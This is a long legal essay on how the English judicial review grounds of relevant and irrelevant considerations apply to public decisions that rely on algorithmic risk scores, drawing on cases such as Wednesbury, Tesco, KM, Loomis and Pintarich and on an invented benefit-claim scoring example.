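# Relevant and Irrelevant Considerations in Judicial Review of AI-Assisted Public Decisions

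## The two legal grounds and how a model's score enters a decision

Judicial review is the procedure by which High Court judges in England and Wales decide whether a public body, such as a minister, council, regulator or government department, has acted lawfully. The judge does not retake the decision. If a council unlawfully refuses a licence, the judge can quash the refusal, which strips it of legal effect, and the council must then reconsider the application. It may well refuse again, provided it does so lawfully. *AI and Public Law*, a lecture Sales (2025) gave to government lawyers as a Justice of the Supreme Court, describes the main kinds of fault a judge looks for: an error in the process, a step outside the legal limits of the power, or a decision beyond the range of reasonable responses.

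Many public powers are discretions, meaning that Parliament gives a public body a choice and does not fix the answer. Two long-standing grounds of judicial review, the relevance grounds, require the body to take relevant considerations into account and to disregard irrelevant ones. Judges developed these grounds for councillors and ministers who read papers and argued in committee. Public bodies now also use scores from computer models when making decisions, and lawyers disagree about whether the grounds still apply when a model's score includes an irrelevant factor or omits a relevant one.

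### The Wednesbury case

The standard statement of the grounds comes from *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1947 but lawyers usually date to 1948, the year of the official law report. The Sunday Entertainments Act 1932 let local authorities license cinemas to open on Sundays, on whatever conditions they thought fit. The council of Wednesbury, in the English Midlands, licensed one cinema on condition that it admit no child under fifteen, with or without an adult. The owners asked for a declaration that the condition was outside the council's powers, but lost before a single judge and again in the Court of Appeal.

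Lord Greene, who presided over the Court of Appeal as Master of the Rolls, gave the only full judgment. He began by saying that a court could not strike down a condition merely because it thought the condition unwise, since Parliament had left the conditions to the council and had provided no appeal against them. Anyone who alleged that the council had broken the law had to prove it. He then stated two limits on the council's discretion that concern relevance. An authority must consider any matter that the statute says or implies it ought to consider. It must disregard any matter that is clearly irrelevant given the subject matter and a fair reading of the Act.

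Lord Greene's example, which he took from a 1926 judgment, was a teacher whom an authority dismisses because she has red hair. As he remarked, this involves two faults at once. The reason is irrelevant, because hair colour has no bearing on whether someone should teach, and the result is one no sensible authority would reach. If the teacher's lessons were also poor, and the authority counted both the lessons and her hair against her, a sensible authority might have dismissed her too, so a challenge to the outcome fails. A challenge to the reasoning can still succeed, subject to materiality, which is the question whether the error made, or could have made, a difference to the outcome.

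At the end of the judgment, Lord Greene said that a court may first investigate what the authority took into account and what it neglected. The court turns to the outcome only if the authority passes that inquiry, and the claimant must then show a conclusion "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". He said that proving this would require something overwhelming, which the cinema owners did not have. Their counsel had not suggested that the council considered anything irrelevant, and the physical and moral health of children was plainly a proper consideration. Honest people held different views on the remaining issue, Sunday cinema, and the council's view prevailed.

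The owners had also relied on an earlier case, *Roberts v Hopwood* (1925), in which a council paid its lowest grade of workers a minimum wage of £4 a week and the district auditor made the councillors personally liable for the money. The judges had called the council's conduct unreasonable, but Lord Greene read the councillors' mistake as one of relevance, because they had fixed the figure by some principle other than the factors that go into a wage. So a court could already use the relevance grounds to examine the factors behind a number, at least where the people who set the number also made the decision under review.

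He treated delegation differently, and it is still a separate ground of review. An authority that hands its discretion to an outside body acts unlawfully, however sensible the arrangement, and the court need not ask what the outside body considered.

### Mandatory, prohibited and permissible considerations

Lord Greene's two rules cover what a statute requires a decision-maker to consider and what it rules out, but most facts about a case fall into neither group. The courts addressed these other facts later, and the wording that English judges now use came partly from New Zealand. In *CREEDNZ Inc v Governor-General* (1981), the New Zealand Court of Appeal heard a challenge to an order that put a smelter project on a "fast track" through the planning system. The claimants argued, among other things, that ministers had left out relevant considerations. Cooke J held that an omission invalidates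 a decision only where the statute, expressly or by implication, obliges the decision-maker to consider the missing factor. It is not enough that the factor could properly have been considered, or that many people, including the judges, would have considered it.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, approved that passage in *Re Findlay* (1984), rejecting four prisoners' challenge to the Home Secretary's policy of restricting parole for people serving long sentences for violence or drug trafficking. He had formed the policy without consulting the Parole Board. In 1995 Simon Brown LJ set out the resulting scheme, and the Supreme Court adopted his version in *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd and others) v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020). Mandatory considerations are those the statute requires the decision-maker to take into account, and prohibited considerations are those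 it rules out. All others are permissible, and the decision-maker may take them into account or not, as he or she judges right.

Judges sort a factor into its class by reading the statute. Occasionally the wording is explicit. The Planning Act 2008, the statute in the Heathrow case, obliges a minister who makes national planning policy to have regard to the desirability of mitigating and adapting to climate change. More often the statute lists no factors, and the judge has to infer relevance from the purpose of the power. In Simon Brown LJ's own case, *R v Somerset County Council ex parte Fewings* (1995), a council had banned deer hunting with hounds on 148 acres of common land where the local hunt had ridden since 1917, mainly because it thought the hunt was cruel to the deer. The council held the land under a power to acquire land for the benefit, improvement or development of its area.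 The Court of Appeal ruled the ban unlawful because the councillors had decided on moral grounds without asking themselves what that power was for. A council with a different power over the same land might have been free to act on the same objection.

Even a worthy factor can be irrelevant. Wolverhampton City Council proposed to take land from Sainsbury's by compulsory purchase so that Tesco could build a supermarket, and Tesco promised to help pay for the restoration of a listed building. In *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd, Regina (on The Application of) v Wolverhampton City Council* (2010) the Supreme Court held, by four judges to three, that the council could not let the promise influence the purchase, because the restoration was an unrelated project. The narrow majority shows that judges who agree on the test can disagree about whether a factor is relevant.

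Omitting a permissible consideration is usually lawful, and the Heathrow litigation clarified the exception. In June 2018 the Transport Secretary issued a national policy statement in favour of a third runway. Environmental groups argued that he had ignored the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The Court of Appeal agreed, holding that the treaty was so obviously material that it was irrational to leave it out. The UK Supreme Court reversed that ruling and divided cases about permissible considerations according to what the decision-maker had done.

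If the decision-maker never thought about the factor, the decision stands unless the omission was irrational by the *Wednesbury* standard. Decision-makers don't have to consider and reject every factor that might conceivably be relevant. If the decision-maker did think about the factor and gave it no weight, the court again intervenes only if that was irrational. The evidence showed that the Transport Secretary had done the latter. He had considered the treaty through the domestic carbon targets that gave effect to it, had expert advice that those targets were sufficient for the time being, and decided to give the treaty no weight beyond that. The judges left open whether it would have been unlawful not to think about the treaty at all, calling that question "not a straightforward issue".

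Courts therefore use irrationality to test two separate questions. The first is whether a reasonable authority could have reached this result. The second is whether a reasonable authority could have decided without considering this factor, and a claimant may win on that point even if a reasonable authority might have reached the same result. An official who considers the right subject but has little information about it may also breach the duty to inquire, which requires reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the legal question.

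The boundary of prohibited considerations is also unclear. Simon Brown LJ referred to factors that the statute clearly identifies as prohibited, whereas Lord Greene's wording covers anything plainly irrelevant. Few statutes expressly forbid an authority to consider hair colour. A judge can say that the statute does so by implication, or that hair colour is a permissible factor which no rational authority would use. A teacher dismissed for hair colour would win on either approach, but when the factor is less absurd, the outcome may depend on which approach the judge takes.

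### Why weight belongs to the decision-maker

When a decision-maker may lawfully consider a factor, courts rarely review how much weight it is given. The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995). Tesco and a rival developer, Tarmac, each wanted to build a superstore at Witney, a congested Oxfordshire town with one bridge over its river. Tesco offered to pay the full £6.6 million cost of a relief road with a new crossing, and a planning inspector recommended its scheme. The Secretary of State preferred Tarmac's. He thought a store would bring less than 10 per cent more traffic than the offices that already had permission, so its connection with the road was tenuous. Tesco complained that he had failed to have regard to its offer.

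The Law Lords held that the Secretary of State had considered the offer and given it little or no weight, as he was entitled to do. Later courts have repeated Lord Keith's distinction between relevance and weight. Whether a consideration is relevant is a question of law for the judges, and a decision-maker who wrongly dismisses one as irrelevant must reconsider the decision. The decision-maker alone decides how much weight to give a relevant consideration, subject to *Wednesbury* unreasonableness. Lord Hoffmann added that the weight can be nil. He also thought that the Secretary of State could lawfully have chosen Tesco because of the road, so a judge who picked between the two outcomes would have been doing the planner's job.

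Claimants have a strong incentive to present a complaint about weight as a complaint about relevance, because arguing that a decision-maker gave evidence too little weight nearly always fails, while arguing that the decision-maker ignored it may succeed.

### How a model produces a score

Suppose a government department wants to find benefit claims that are likely to be wrong. It starts with past claims that its staff have investigated and judged right or wrong. It also has facts about each claim, such as the claimant's age, declared income, address history and time of application. The facts that the model uses as inputs are called features. A computer program then searches for the numbers, called learned weights, that best separate the wrong past claims from the right ones. When a new claim arrives, the model combines the claim's features with these weights to produce a score. The department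 picks a threshold, which is the score that triggers action on a claim.

Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021), contrasts machine learning with rules-based systems, in which programmers write and fully control every "if this, then that" instruction. Public bodies have long used rules-based systems, which can be as simple as a decision tree on paper. Machine learning instead builds its model from data. In deep learning, a type of machine learning, several hidden layers of interconnected nodes lie between the input and the result, which makes it much harder to see what any one input contributed.

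In an invented example, a department suspends a benefit claim if its model scores the claim at 60 points or more. The model adds 35 points if the claimant's declared income does not match other records, 5 for each recent change of address, 12 for applying after midnight and 10 for living in a certain postcode. Claimant A has the income mismatch, moved twice recently, applied after midnight and lives in that postcode. Claimant B differs only in having moved four times.

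| Feature | Points | Claimant A | Claimant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income mismatch | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Recent changes of address | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Application after midnight | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Postcode | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Score | | 67 | 77 |

Both claims cross the threshold, A's by 7 points and B's by 17, and the whole difference between them is B's two extra moves.

The four features differ in how they bear on the legal question, which is presumably whether there is reason to doubt the claimant's entitlement. An income mismatch is directly relevant. A change of address may be relevant if the benefit depends on housing costs or on who lives in the household. The hour of the application has no evident bearing on what anyone is owed. It adds 12 points to the score because past claims made after midnight turned out wrong more often. A feature passes this statistical test if it correlates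 with the outcome, but its legal relevance depends on the purpose of the statute, so it can pass either test and fail the other.

The word "weight" also means different things in the two settings. In *Tesco* it was the importance that a minister chose to give to one developer's offer in a planning dispute. In the model it is a number that a program fitted to old cases before claimant A applied, and possibly nobody has ever judged that a postcode deserves 10 points. The legal rule on weight still affects what A can argue. If A argues that the postcode should have added 2 points instead of 10, a court will treat that as a dispute about weight. An argument that it should have added nothing, because it has no place in the decision, is about relevance, assuming that a feature inside a model is a "consideration" of the department's.

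Few machine-learning models can be broken down by feature as neatly as this one. Sales contrasts learning algorithms with older statistical methods, in which people select the variables and can point to a coefficient for each. Learning algorithms find their own patterns in the data and do not tie their results to the explanatory power of particular variables. The effect of a postcode might depend on the hour of the application, the number of moves and many other features, so there is no single figure of "10 for postcode". A model is opaque when a person cannot follow how it gets from features to score, whether because of this complexity, because the supplier keeps the workings secret or because the person cannot read code.

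The department can usually measure how often the model is right. Williams explains the measures with a made-up system that has to pick out pictures of suns from 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It selects seven pictures, of which four are suns. Its sensitivity, the share of suns that it found, is 4 out of 14. Its precision, the share of its selections that were correct, is 4 out of 7. Its overall accuracy is 10 out of 23, because it also correctly left out six of the bolts. Which figure matters depends on which mistake is worse, and in cancer screening a missed case is likely to be worse than a false alarm. Setting a threshold involves the same kind of choice. If the department in the invented example raised its threshold from 60 to 70, claimant A would escape suspension and claimant B would not, and the department would miss more of the claims that really are wrong. People make that choice,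 even where a program has fitted all the weights. Even good results on these measures do not show which feature took a particular claimant's score over the threshold.

### Automated decisions, assisted decisions and triage

A department can use the same score in three ways. In an automated decision, the outcome takes effect with no meaningful human involvement in the individual case. For example, claimant A scores 67 and the payments stop. In an assisted decision, an official sees the score and decides whether to suspend payments. The official is the person who holds the legal power or acts on the public body's behalf. In triage, the score only selects cases for closer attention. Claims A and B go into an investigator's queue, and the payments continue unless the investigator finds a problem.

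Parliament has allowed automated decisions in social security for more than a quarter of a century. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, a benefit decision that falls to the Secretary of State may be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section specifies who or what may decide, but it does not list what the computer may or may not use.

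Data protection law gives the fullest legal description of the line between automated and assisted decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains that they replaced a general prohibition that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive regime built around safeguards. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes what meaningful involvement requires. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), the person involved should review the decision in time to affect it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data and factors behind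 the output. They must do this in every case, and occasional spot checks do not count. In the draft's example, a manager is meaningfully involved when they issue a warning for lateness after reviewing records flagged by a clocking-in system. A system that profiles people and settles both their entitlement to a benefit and its amount makes solely automated decisions.

These criteria help sort cases, but they are used in a different body of law. An official who fully understands the system and has full authority to depart from it may satisfy every criterion and still rely on a prohibited consideration.

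Triage seems to be the mildest use of AI, and Sales suggests that the law may sometimes confine AI to it, with the system raising "red flags" for a human to examine. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm for triage, to choose which universal credit claims to investigate. The Home Office's "streaming" tool, which graded visa applications by risk, went further. An official still made the decision, but according to Sales the ratings significantly affected which applications succeeded. The Home Office agreed to abandon the tool in 2020 after a legal challenge. Whatever a department calls its tool, a rating that stays on the file when the official comes to decide has become part of an assisted decision.

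No complete count of such systems exists. The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the charity's register had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025. No statute deals specifically with how public bodies in general may use them, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took up the question that year. It described judicial review as "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* (2025). For now, a claimant in A's position has to argue from Lord Greene's two rules and the case law that developed from them.

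## The view that the existing grounds already apply

On one view, Lord Greene's two rules are enough and claimant A needs no new doctrine. The court reviews an official's decision. The score was one of the materials before that official, like an inspector's report or an expert's memorandum, so the court asks what the official did with it. Sales gave the most authoritative statement of this view in his lecture of 5 November 2025. He said that "in some respects" judicial review already has "ready-made tools" for scrutinising automated decisions, and that many of the difficulties will be ones judges have long faced with statistics and other technical parts of administration. He also expects new problems, and wants judges to adapt the existing concepts to them case by case.

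Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, argued that English administrative law is flexible enough for machine learning, because judges made its rules long ago and have since applied them to the welfare state, privatisation and executive agencies. Oswald considered decisions in which a human approves or applies the algorithm's output. The view is strongest for such decisions, since the court can examine an official's conduct.

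Supporters of this view also respond to the objection that nobody can inspect a model's reasoning. Courts cannot inspect a minister's thinking directly either, but they have managed to review ministers' decisions by reading the papers they saw and the reasons they gave. Oswald addresses the related worry that lawyers would demand more of algorithms than of people. Patients often accept a diagnosis without a breakdown of how the doctor reached it, but the doctor is trained, works under continuing oversight and must be ready to explain. On her account, the same legal standard would apply to people and algorithms, adapted to how algorithm-assisted decisions are made.

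### When the official stops at the score

Suppose the official who receives claimant A's score of 67 also has a letter from A's employer, explaining that the income mismatch arose because the payroll office reported one month's wages twice. The official sees that 67 is over the threshold of 60 and suspends the claim without opening the letter. Sales says that an official who follows a system's prompt "to the exclusion of other factors" that ought to affect the decision may in effect have ignored relevant considerations. The court can reach that finding without learning that A's postcode added 10 points. It needs the file and the official's account of what they read. It also has to rule that the letter was a mandatory consideration, which is easy to justify if the power is to suspend claims that are in doubt and the letter resolves the doubt.

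The same facts would support a complaint that the official fettered their discretion by applying a rule so rigidly that they stopped considering the individual case. Sales warns in his discussion of that ground that there will always be someone with relevant facts that the algorithm was not trained to handle. Fettering may be easier to prove if the official suspends every claim above 60, because the claimant can point to that practice without identifying what the official failed to read. The relevance ground suits a case in which the official usually reads the file but did not do so this time. Automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine, could produce either failure.

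### When the score answers a different question

Sales says that an official who uses an output to support a decision it was not meant to support may also be relying on an irrelevant consideration. Say the department passed A's 67 points to a council's housing office, and a housing officer treated them as a sign of dishonesty and moved A down the waiting list. A would have a clear objection, because the score has no bearing on how badly A needs a home. Nor does it show dishonesty, since it measures how closely a benefit claim resembles past claims that turned out to be wrong, many of them perhaps through honest mistakes.

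The mismatch is often harder to spot. After charging a suspect, the police in England and Wales must release them unless the custody officer has reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary for one of several purposes, such as preventing an offence or an injury. Oswald points out that a forecast of reoffending is relevant to whether detention is necessary but does not settle it. A suspect who is likely to reoffend may not need to be detained if bail conditions or a place on a drug programme would deal with the risk. An officer who detains everyone labelled "high risk" is applying the tool designers' test instead of Parliament's. The label makes this easier to do because it presents a likelihood calculated from similar people's reoffending as a judgement about this suspect.

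Here the court needs two documents, the statute and some statement of what the tool predicts, and both should be easy to get. This is a strength of the view, because a claimant can prove a mismatch between the two without expert evidence on the model's learned weights.

However, most scores that officials use will have been built for roughly the decision being made. Sales recognises that an authority may then argue that the score was a permissible consideration, meaning one it could take into account but did not have to. If the judge agrees, the claimant has to show irrationality.

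Parliament did not have models in mind when it passed most of the statutes that officials apply. Sales thinks judges should treat an Act as "always speaking", which means applying its old words to new circumstances, and ask why Parliament wanted a factor considered. If the purpose was consistent outcomes, a model's inputs may cause no difficulty. If it was fairness, dignity or morality, a model is unlikely to treat the factor as relevant in the way Parliament intended. For instance, a duty to consider hardship might require someone to read about the hardship, and adding 5 points to a score for it would not be enough. Sales thinks Parliament is best placed to settle such questions but doubts that it will find the time.

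### Four matters for the court to check

In a less clear-cut case the official reads the whole file, uses a score designed for the purpose and gives it some weight. Sales says courts should scrutinise whether the official has considered four matters in particular, which he takes almost word for word from Oswald.

The official should have considered whether the model's inputs have an explainable and ultimately justifiable link to the purpose of the decision. A statistician may accept any feature that predicts the outcome, even shoe size, to use the criminologist Richard Berk's example. Oswald quotes the designers of a parole model in Philadelphia, who saw "little penalty" in adding weak predictors, so a model can accumulate features that nobody has considered individually. She expects judges to be fairly tolerant. They have allowed public bodies a wide choice of legitimate factors, and she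 thinks they may be reluctant to strike down a predictor that has some causal explanation, is unbiased and connects with the programme's aims.

Oswald's harder example is marital status. In 1926 the Court of Appeal upheld an authority's decision to dismiss all its married women teachers, in the case from which Lord Greene took his example of the red-haired teacher. Oswald asks how people would now react to marital status as a predictor, and observes that it is perhaps not far from the demographic features and poverty indicators in recent criminal justice models. To check the link between each feature and the decision, a court would need a list of the features and a reason for each, preferably written before anyone sued. Claimant A's department could explain in a sentence why it used the income mismatch, but for the hour at which the application was made it could offer only a correlation.

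A model can do well in testing and badly in live use, so performance in live use calls for different evidence. A model trained on adult male offenders may have little relevance to women or juveniles. Oswald describes an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin with programs that classified documents as being about Christianity or atheism. One program scored well on the test documents but relied on words such as "Posting" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either. People who chose between two programs by their test accuracy tended to pick the worse one. When the researchers showed them which words had driven individual results, people with some knowledge of the subject could see the fault.

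The court would therefore want error rates from real cases, broken down by the kinds of people the tool scores, and evidence that the official knew those rates. They can be hard to produce. When judges use a tool to decide bail, nobody learns whether the defendants they detained would have offended if released. The department in the invented example has a similar problem because it learns whether a low-scoring claim was wrong only if somebody investigates it.

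It is also unclear who has to know about a tool's uncertainties. Oswald accepts that a police officer called to possible domestic violence may have to decide quickly whether to make an arrest, and that details of the uncertainties might not help at that moment. She would make those details available to the managers who oversee the tool's use. Sales describes the check in terms of the human decision-maker, which does not settle whether a well-informed manager can make up for an officer who has never seen an error rate.

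The check closest to the traditional case law is the importance of factors outside the model. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast serious offending to help custody officers choose people for a programme that offered an alternative to court. As of 2018 it used only the force's own data, with nothing from neighbouring forces or the Police National Computer. A custody officer might also know about a suspect's job, family, mental health or links with organised crime. Oswald says officers must take all such relevant factors into account and record how they did so. The court needs this record, ideally a note made at the time that sets out what the officer weighed against the score and why the score did or did not prevail.

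Even an accurate prediction can leave out the important factor. Oswald imagines a dental school that admits a student who then does poorly, as an algorithm had predicted. The school was not necessarily wrong to admit him, because it may have had a policy of taking applicants from deprived backgrounds, and that policy may have outweighed the prediction.

Uncertainty about causation is the most demanding of the four. Suppose late-night benefit claims go wrong more often because many come from shift workers, whose pay varies from week to week. The hour is then a sign of irregular earnings and does not itself cause errors. A claimant with a fixed salary who applies at one in the morning still gets the same 12 points. An official can discount those points only if they know that the hour is a sign of irregular earnings. The court would need to know what the designers had found out about why each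 important feature predicts errors, and what the official's screen showed about it.

Oswald asks whether uncertain causes should matter at all if a model's purpose is to predict, but she does not settle how much weight they should carry. The answer probably depends on how the score is used. A department can do without causes if it only uses the score to decide which files to open first. If it stops someone's payments, it owes that person a decision about their own entitlement, and the fact that similar claims went wrong is a weak basis for that decision.

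Oswald wrote all four checks as guidance for officials deciding whether an output is relevant. Sales would have courts look for them, but under *CREEDNZ* and *Findlay* an omission makes a decision unlawful only if the missing matter was a mandatory consideration. Social security legislation is unlikely to mention a model's live error rate, so a judge would have to read a duty to consider it into the statute, or hold that no rational official could have used the score without asking about it. That holding seems plausible for a tool that stops people's income, but less so for one that sorts a queue. Under *Tesco*, an official who has considered a poor error rate may still give it no weight, unless that too is irrational. The checks would therefore help against officials who use a score thoughtlessly, but much less against those who think it over and still trust a bad model.

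### Records of the whole process

Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, also starts from existing law. She combines it with data protection law and a technical account of the systems to identify questions for a reviewing court. Her authorities on relevance are orthodox: *Wednesbury*, *Fewings* and *Venables*. In *Venables*, the Home Secretary acted unlawfully by taking account of public demands and newspaper campaigns when he set the minimum term, or tariff, for two boys convicted of murder. She also cites provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation that require personal data to be accurate, adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing.

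The data protection rules could help claimant A because the Regulation expressly requires A's data to be relevant, while the benefits statute may list no factors. But under data protection law, the data must be relevant to the purpose for which the department processes it, and the department largely defines that purpose for itself. In a *Wednesbury* case, the judge assesses relevance against the purpose for which Parliament gave the power. A department that defined its purpose as "predicting incorrect claims" could therefore call the postcode relevant under the Regulation and still have to defend using it under the statute.

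In later work, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) build on the fact that judicial review has always treated decision-making as a process that starts before the decision and continues into its consequences. For a model, that process includes commissioning the system, choosing the training data, testing, individual use and any later investigation. They argue that faults often originate outside the model, for example in the purpose for which an organisation uses it or in a mistaken assumption about what it does, and that an explanation of the model's workings will miss these. This is the best reply to the claim that an opaque model puts the decision beyond review. If managers bought a tool for one task and used it for another, the court needs emails and training manuals more than it needs the code.

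The reply works only if somebody kept the documents. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for when the people who build and run a system do not think to record its organisational side. They want selective records kept at every stage, because too much information can hide the relevant part, just as too little can.

### Savva and KM: care budgets by points

Courts have already applied ordinary public law to automated calculations. Another lecture by Sales, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), uses the Court of Appeal's decision in *Johnson* (2020) as an example. Universal credit falls when a claimant earns wages, and the regulations counted whatever wages arrived in each monthly period. Someone whose payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday could receive two salaries in one period and lose much of that month's benefit. The government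 defended the rule partly because it kept the automated calculation simple for millions of claimants. The judges held the rule irrational. The fault was in a rule that anyone could read, so the judges did not have to work out what a model had relied on.

The English cases closest to a scoring model concern care for disabled people. Mrs Savva received a personal budget from Kensington and Chelsea council to buy her care. She filled in a self-assessment questionnaire, then another after a hospital visit. According to New Law Journal's *Social security* (2010), her points went up, but her budget stayed the same and nobody gave her reasons. Her solicitors then learned that the council had used a resource allocation system, which Solicitors Journal's *social welfare* describes as a mathematical tool that Department of Health guidance promoted. The system assessed her needs in relation to the needs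 and budgets of other people in the area. The High Court judgment, *R (Savva) v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea*, records that the system generated an "indicative" figure for her new budget, which a panel of two managers met to consider on 21 December 2009.

Mrs Savva challenged the council's use of a formula and its failure to explain how it had reached her budget. The High Court held that the panel had to give reasons. In October 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld the use of the formula because the council had treated its result as a starting point and not as decisive (Garden Court Chambers, 2010). Once the council had assessed her eligible needs, it had an absolute duty to provide services that met them or enough money to buy those services. *Ed Mitchell on legal judgements affecting disabled people* adds that, as a safeguard, social workers would check that the computer's figure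 could pay for sufficient care. According to Legal Action Group's *R (Savva) v Kensington & Chelsea RLBC*, the formula is lawful if the council adjusts the result to meet the person's needs and gives adequate reasons for the final budget.

The UK Supreme Court described the use of such a formula in much more detail in *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012). KM was 26, had been born without eyes, and had learning difficulties and several other medical conditions. The council classed all his needs as critical and offered him about £85,000 a year, but he asked for £120,000.

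Cambridgeshire had built its points table from payments to 260 existing recipients, attributing part of each payment to each of the person's needs. One point was worth £455 and the maximum, 55 points, about £61,000, so the amounts did not rise in proportion to the points. KM scored 62. For people above the maximum, the council had a further calculator, which added money if a carer had to stay awake at night, if two carers had to work at once or if a carer needed specialist skills.

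| Calculation | Points table | Further calculator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of May 2009 | £61,000 | £6,000 | £67,000 |
| Offer of January 2010 | £61,000 | £24,000 | £85,000 |
| May 2009, if the council had counted help from his family | about £46,000 | nothing | about £46,000 |

Neither offer took account of any care from KM's mother, brother or sister, although the council did not believe they would stop helping him. The larger offer also assumed that he needed 14 hours of paid specialist care a day.

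Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, thought the £61,000 must already have included some of the cost of night care or specialist skills, and he did not understand how the council knew how much of that cost to leave out of the addition. He put the problem aside because the total was only a starting point. He held that it was "crucial" for the council then to cost the actual services in reasonable detail and judge whether the total was too high, too low or about right. The council had done this, though only in general terms. Fourteen hours of care a day at just under £15 an hour came to £75,000, which left £10,000 for education, therapy and leisure. KM lost his case. The formula was rational given the cross-check, and its errors had probably favoured him. The council's reasons had been poor, but it had since explained itself in evidence, and Lord Wilson saw no point in quashing the decision.

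A court that accepts a formula it cannot fully follow, because officials checked the result another way, is applying the existing-grounds view. But that check was available only because care has a price, so anyone can multiply the hours by an hourly rate and compare the result with £85,000. No similar calculation exists for the probability that a claimant is dishonest or that a prisoner will reoffend. The department in the invented example could cross-check by investigating A's claim before it stopped the payments, but a parole board has no comparable check because it cannot wait to see what the prisoner does.

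The challenges were also to rationality, method and reasons, so these cases do not decide how the relevance grounds apply to the factors inside a formula. *KM* came close to that question. The House of Lords had held in *Barry* (1997) that a council may consider its limited resources when deciding which needs it must meet. Both sides in *KM* accepted that resources are irrelevant when the council then works out which services will meet those needs and what they will cost. If shortage of money had held down the payments to the 260 people, the points table would have brought that factor into the costing indirectly. The UK Supreme Court did not have to consider whether that would count as relying on an irrelevant consideration. The systems in these cases also did not use machine learning. Council staff had built the points table and could say what each need was worth and why.

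### Loomis: a risk score in sentencing

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the use of a risk score in sentencing in *State v Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner keeps its workings secret. The scores put him at high risk of reoffending. The sentencing judge referred to them, ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

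Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, because he could not check a secret method for accuracy, the scores described groups and not him, and the tool took account of his sex. The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of the tool. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and not as the deciding factor on whether the person can safely be supervised in the community. Reports that include a score must carry written warnings. The court also made the point about groups, in a passage that Oswald quotes, saying that the assessment "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will reoffend".

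These restrictions resemble in substance the checks that Sales proposes. They concern what the human does with the score, and they leave the method secret. But *Loomis* was an appeal against a criminal sentence under American constitutional law, and the court did not have to ask whether a statute made any factor mandatory or prohibited. The court was also more lenient about the tool's purpose. COMPAS was designed to help prison and probation staff decide on treatment and supervision, and the court required a warning to judges that it had not been developed for sentencing. Under the approach that Sales describes, an English court might treat the same fact as evidence of an irrelevant consideration.

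Loomis's argument about sex comes closest to the English grounds. The court accepted that COMPAS used sex as an input and thought this made the scores more accurate. It then held that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex. The judge had given other reasons for the sentence, and the court looked for reliance on sex in those reasons, even though sex was already an input to the score the judge had read.

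## The view that the grounds miss most machine-learning decisions

Sceptics expect most claimants to face the same difficulty as Eric Loomis, because courts examine the human's reasons and not the score. They can accept that the relevance grounds work when an official leaves a letter unopened or uses a score for the wrong purpose, but they doubt that the grounds reach what happens inside the model. They argue that Lord Greene's rules presuppose a mind that weighs considerations, that courts do not look at the model once an official has signed the decision, and that claimants cannot plead an error nobody can trace. The second argument has the most support in decided cases.

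### Whether a decision needs a mind

On this view, only someone who can think about a factor can take it into account or overlook it. A model that adds 12 points to claimant A's score for applying after midnight is doing arithmetic, not judging whether the hour matters. If the payments then stop automatically, no official has judged that either. The hour affected the outcome, but on this view nobody wrongly took it into account.

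The Federal Court of Australia came close to this reasoning in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and by November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer discussed the request with both men, then keyed some details into a computer template for bulk letters and had the letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later demanded the remaining interest and eventually waived only part of it. Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived all of it.

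He lost by two judges to one. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. A decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought the situation unlikely to arise often.

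Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" now that computers do part or all of the deciding. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the outward act for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but a letter from an authorised tax officer about a request on his desk would pass even if he never checked the text, just as it would if he had signed a typist's mistaken version of a letter he dictated. Otherwise, Kerr said, officials could disown their letters by giving evidence about their private thoughts. He also doubted that such cases would be rare. The High Court of Australia refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 because it had too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

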